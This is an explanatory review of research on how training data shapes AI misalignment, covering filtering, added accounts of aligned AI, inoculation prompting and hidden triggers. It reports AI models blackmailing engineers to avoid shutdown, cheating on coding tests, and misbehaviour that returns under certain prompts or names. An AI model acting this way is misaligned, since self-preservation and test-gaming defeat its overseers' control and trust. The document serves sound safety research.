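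People would have to agree on what counts as a mistake before anyone could build a classifier that never wrongly deleted minority dialects, news or medical advice, and never missed hostility that uses no slur. Welbl and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.49 on whether text was toxic, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Stranisci and Hardmeier found disagreement between classifiers too, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that another one flagged.

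Even a filter that judged content perfectly could weaken a model by removing harmful text the model needs to learn to recognize harm. It would also miss traits hidden in lists of numbers, and it wouldn't stop a model from assembling harmful answers from harmless facts. Testing the trained model can fail to catch what the filter missed. Clarke and colleagues' student model behaved normally until someone mentioned Michael, so a developer who didn't know to try that name would probably have found nothing wrong.

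## Removing accounts of AI systems that misbehave

Ordinary safety filters usually keep novels about murderous computers and essays predicting that AI will deceive its makers. Some researchers worry that these texts teach a model how AI systems behave. If most of the AI systems in a model's pretraining data lie to people, resist shutdown or seize power, the model may behave the same way after post-training teaches it to answer as an AI assistant.

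Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, described this risk in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). Misalignment here means behavior that goes against the developers' intentions. Turner called for researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies at small scale, and for an AI company to then try the remedies at large scale. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still considers the idea "pretty hypothetical".

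The most direct remedy is to filter these accounts out of the training data. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* proposes having a language model check pretraining documents against principles the developer has chosen, then remove or revise those that show deception or power-seeking. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers on scheming, which also addresses the concern that a model that already had bad goals could avoid getting caught by using a detailed account of how developers monitor AI systems. Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge of this kind than against bad tendencies.

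Other researchers fear that filtering would leave a model ignorant of the cases that most require good judgment. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter argued that a model that had never encountered reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task) would probably try it less often in later training, but would still try it eventually. Without any context for what it was doing, the model might then learn worse lessons from being rewarded and correct itself less. The researchers who ran the study didn't expect to recommend filtering either. They thought it would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, and so less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers.

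### A word list for AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, varying what the data contained about AI.

For the filtered model, the researchers deleted documents using a list of 685 terms. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough on their own for a document to be deleted. Others counted only in combination. For example, the filter deleted a document that mentioned a robot if it also contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining text.

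The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 accounts of AI or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people in a labeled sample, and accepted many false positives. One deleted document was a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The filter therefore removed most discussion of AI, neutral or negative, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a developer removed only the accounts of misconduct. They consider the list too crude for commercial models.

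### Adding accounts of good and bad AI

To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published work on AI safety. The main set has 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts, and the held-out set has 1,503 based on a textbook.

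For each question in the main set, other language models wrote thousands of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, about an AI system in a similar situation. The AI took the misaligned action in half of them and the aligned one in the rest. The researchers added one kind or the other to the unfiltered data, where it made up about 1% of the tokens. They had no documents written for the held-out questions.

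The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "Late" means the researchers added the documents only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end.

| Training data | Base model, main set | Base model, held-out set | After post-training, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
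| Misaligned AI added late | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI added late | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Filtered, with aligned AI added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate of choosing the misaligned action by 14 percentage points on the main set and 18 on the held-out set. Adding accounts of aligned AI lowered it by about 35 points on both, even though the data still contained all the natural accounts of bad AI. Doing both lowered the base model's rate slightly further, but post-training erased that advantage.

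The accounts of aligned AI often showed an AI system considering the misaligned action, rejecting it and explaining why. The safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment similarly paired a specific harm with a correction. The researchers suggest that the filtered model did worse because it had seen almost nothing about how an AI system should act when the stakes are high. They could have tested how much including the rejected option matters by adding accounts in which the AI does the right thing and no alternative comes up.

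Adding uplifting fiction worked much less well. The researchers used old novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. They suggest this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model can't generalize from everyday kindness to a decision about its own shutdown. The other documents also had an advantage because they closely matched the test. The held-out questions partly address this concern, but the same model wrote them in the same format and about similar dilemmas.

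### When accounts of bad AI seemed to help

After post-training, the model that had trained on accounts of misaligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action less often (26.9%) than the unfiltered model (34.9%). The researchers cite the explanation Li and colleagues gave for toxic text, that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to suppress later.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. The model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially early in the second stage of pretraining, before any post-training, while the data still contained the same share of accounts of misaligned AI. The researchers could not explain the drop. When they added the accounts late, the post-trained model had a misalignment rate of 45.7%, clearly worse than the unfiltered model's. The late version contained less than a tenth as many tokens from these accounts, so timing seems to have mattered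 more than amount. A developer who kept such accounts in the hope of a safer model could end up with a less safe one.

Training one model cost about $35,000, and the researchers trained only one for each kind of data. Their error estimates cover differences in prompt wording but not differences between training runs. They would need several more runs to establish that the reversal is real.

Their post-training was also poorly suited to the problem, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and few dealt with deception or power-seeking. This post-training left the filtered model's rate unchanged and slightly raised the rate of the model trained on accounts of aligned AI.

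### Do two-choice questions predict conduct?

Two checks suggest that the researchers' questions do measure misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The researchers also fine-tuned their own models on harmful advice, which is known to cause broad misalignment, and those models then chose the misaligned action substantially more often.

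A low rate is less informative. GPT-5.2's answers show that a capable model can easily tell which option its developers want, but a model that recognizes the right action may not take it, as with Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Choosing between two written options also requires no planning or tool use, and the choice has no consequences. The researchers say their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

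Rates near 50% are also hard to interpret. A model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50% when the researchers average over both orders, and the unfiltered base model was the most inclined to choose by position. Some of its 44.7% may reflect confusion more than a preference for misconduct, so filtering may have reduced misalignment by less than it appears from the table. Position can't explain rates far from 50%, such as 73.5% or 0.9%.

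Describing Llama 2 7B in the prompt as helpful, honest and harmless also lowered the rate at which it chose the misaligned action, from 44.1% with no description of its role to 18.8%. OLMo 3 7B, whose post-training recipe the researchers largely copied, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with no description, which is close to the rate for the models trained on accounts of aligned AI. This suggests that a developer may be able to get a similar result without adding those accounts, but the comparison is loose because OLMo 3 7B had different pretraining and an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

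A personality test gives some support to the worry that filtering leaves a model ignorant. On questions about traits such as manipulativeness and psychopathy, the filtered base model gave answers closer to random and scored worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Post-training removed most of these differences.

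The fine-tuning on harmful advice also tested how well each model resisted later bad training. The researchers used sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. All four main models, including the one trained on accounts of aligned AI, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. None was consistently more resistant than the others. This doesn't support the forum commenter's prediction that bad examples would harm a filtered model more, but it also gives developers no reason to expect filtering to protect a model. Harmless fine-tuning on coding and multiple-choice questions left each model's misalignment rate roughly unchanged.

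### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

Anthropic had a practical reason to study the same problem. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was among them. These tests come closer to measuring conduct than a choice between two options does, because the model has to come up with the blackmail itself.

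*Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports that Anthropic attributes the behavior mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic responded by adding training stories in which AI characters face similar dilemmas, choose differently and explain the values behind their choice. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test.

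This agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that good examples can outweigh bad ones that stay in the data. It is weaker evidence that evil AI in fiction caused the blackmail, because stories about refusing to blackmail people could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A perfect score is also less impressive when the training stories resemble the test.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

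Fine-tuning data can also contain misconduct, such as programs that cheat on tests. Filtering it out may be impractical because the developer can't reliably find the bad examples or needs them to teach a useful skill. Two groups independently proposed inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to ask for the bad behavior and leaves the answers unchanged. The developer then uses the trained model without that request. The method is similar to conditional training, except that the label is an instruction and the developer needs no matching set of good examples.

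In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the resulting model answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals.

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most where it predicts the data poorly. Once the prompt mentions Spanish, the model predicts Spanish words well, so there is little pressure on it to adopt Spanish everywhere. It still predicts the capitals poorly, so it learns them. If this explanation is right, the content of the prompt should matter, and it does. In training on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

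In another test, the researchers first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation. Whether an inoculation prompt works may therefore depend on what the model already knows. If so, a model whose pretraining data contained nothing about cheating or malice might be harder to inoculate against them, though nobody has tested this.

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow habit each one taught, such as writing insecure code. In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the narrow habit itself. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed any other. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model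 cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before fine-tuning.

The method also reduced toxicity in a model trained on hostile Reddit replies, but small changes in wording could stop it from working. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked, while asking for one that would "trigger a moderation API" did not. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually worked better, which gives developers a rough way to choose one. However, developers still have to know in advance what behavior to ask for, and early results suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.

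### Misconduct that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation can also leave behind bad behavior that certain prompts trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tested it with other prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers from this model, though not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

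In another experiment, the training data led models to adopt Hitler's identity. Without inoculation, models gave the name Hitler in 31% of answers when asked who they were. Inoculated models almost never did, but the rate rose to close to 100% when the researchers used the inoculation prompt. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behavior back.

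These models had mostly trained on answers from other sources. The problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. With that exact prompt, it then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. With similar or opposite prompts, it gave none. This is encouraging for Anthropic, which has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers. But the benefit did not hold for every model tested.

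*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they produced internal activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted this effect better than text similarity did. A developer could use it to anticipate which prompts are risky and test those first.

Dubiński and colleagues' results also suggest that incomplete filtering can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with 20%. Filtering out most of the insecure code would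 therefore have made little difference to the hidden misalignment. Clarke and colleagues' results with diluted data support the same conclusion.

Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code helped more, reducing the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

If a prompt that asks for bad behavior can stop a model from learning it, removing the prompt might make the model more likely to learn it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that this can happen even when none of the training answers contains the bad behavior.

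Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by handling that test as a special case. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it cheated 28% of the time. They discarded every cheating answer, checked the rest by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than before. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, training on the same answers made the model cheat less.

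The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, which the filter left in. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In some, the model considered cheating but decided against it. Because no system prompt explained this attention to the tests, the model learned to think about passing them unprompted, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts when solving new problems.

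Hidden traits of the kind Cloud and colleagues found may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation. Those traits rarely pass between different base models, and here training on the honest answers also made GPT-4o cheat more. It made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less, but they still cheated more than after training that kept the system prompt.

The final dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. It still matters for developers who collect runs under one prompt, filter them by their final result and train on them under a different prompt, because a run with an honest result can still contain reasoning that sets a bad example.

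The experiment also complicates the finding that accounts of an AI rejecting a bad action are helpful. Tice and colleagues' documents explained why the AI chose well, whereas many of the reasoning passages in this experiment focused on the tests and gave no reason for being honest. A commenter in the online discussion suggested fine-tuning on the answers alone and predicted that most of the extra cheating would disappear. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. Rewriting the reasoning to explain why cheating is wrong would show whether the explanation accounts for the different results.
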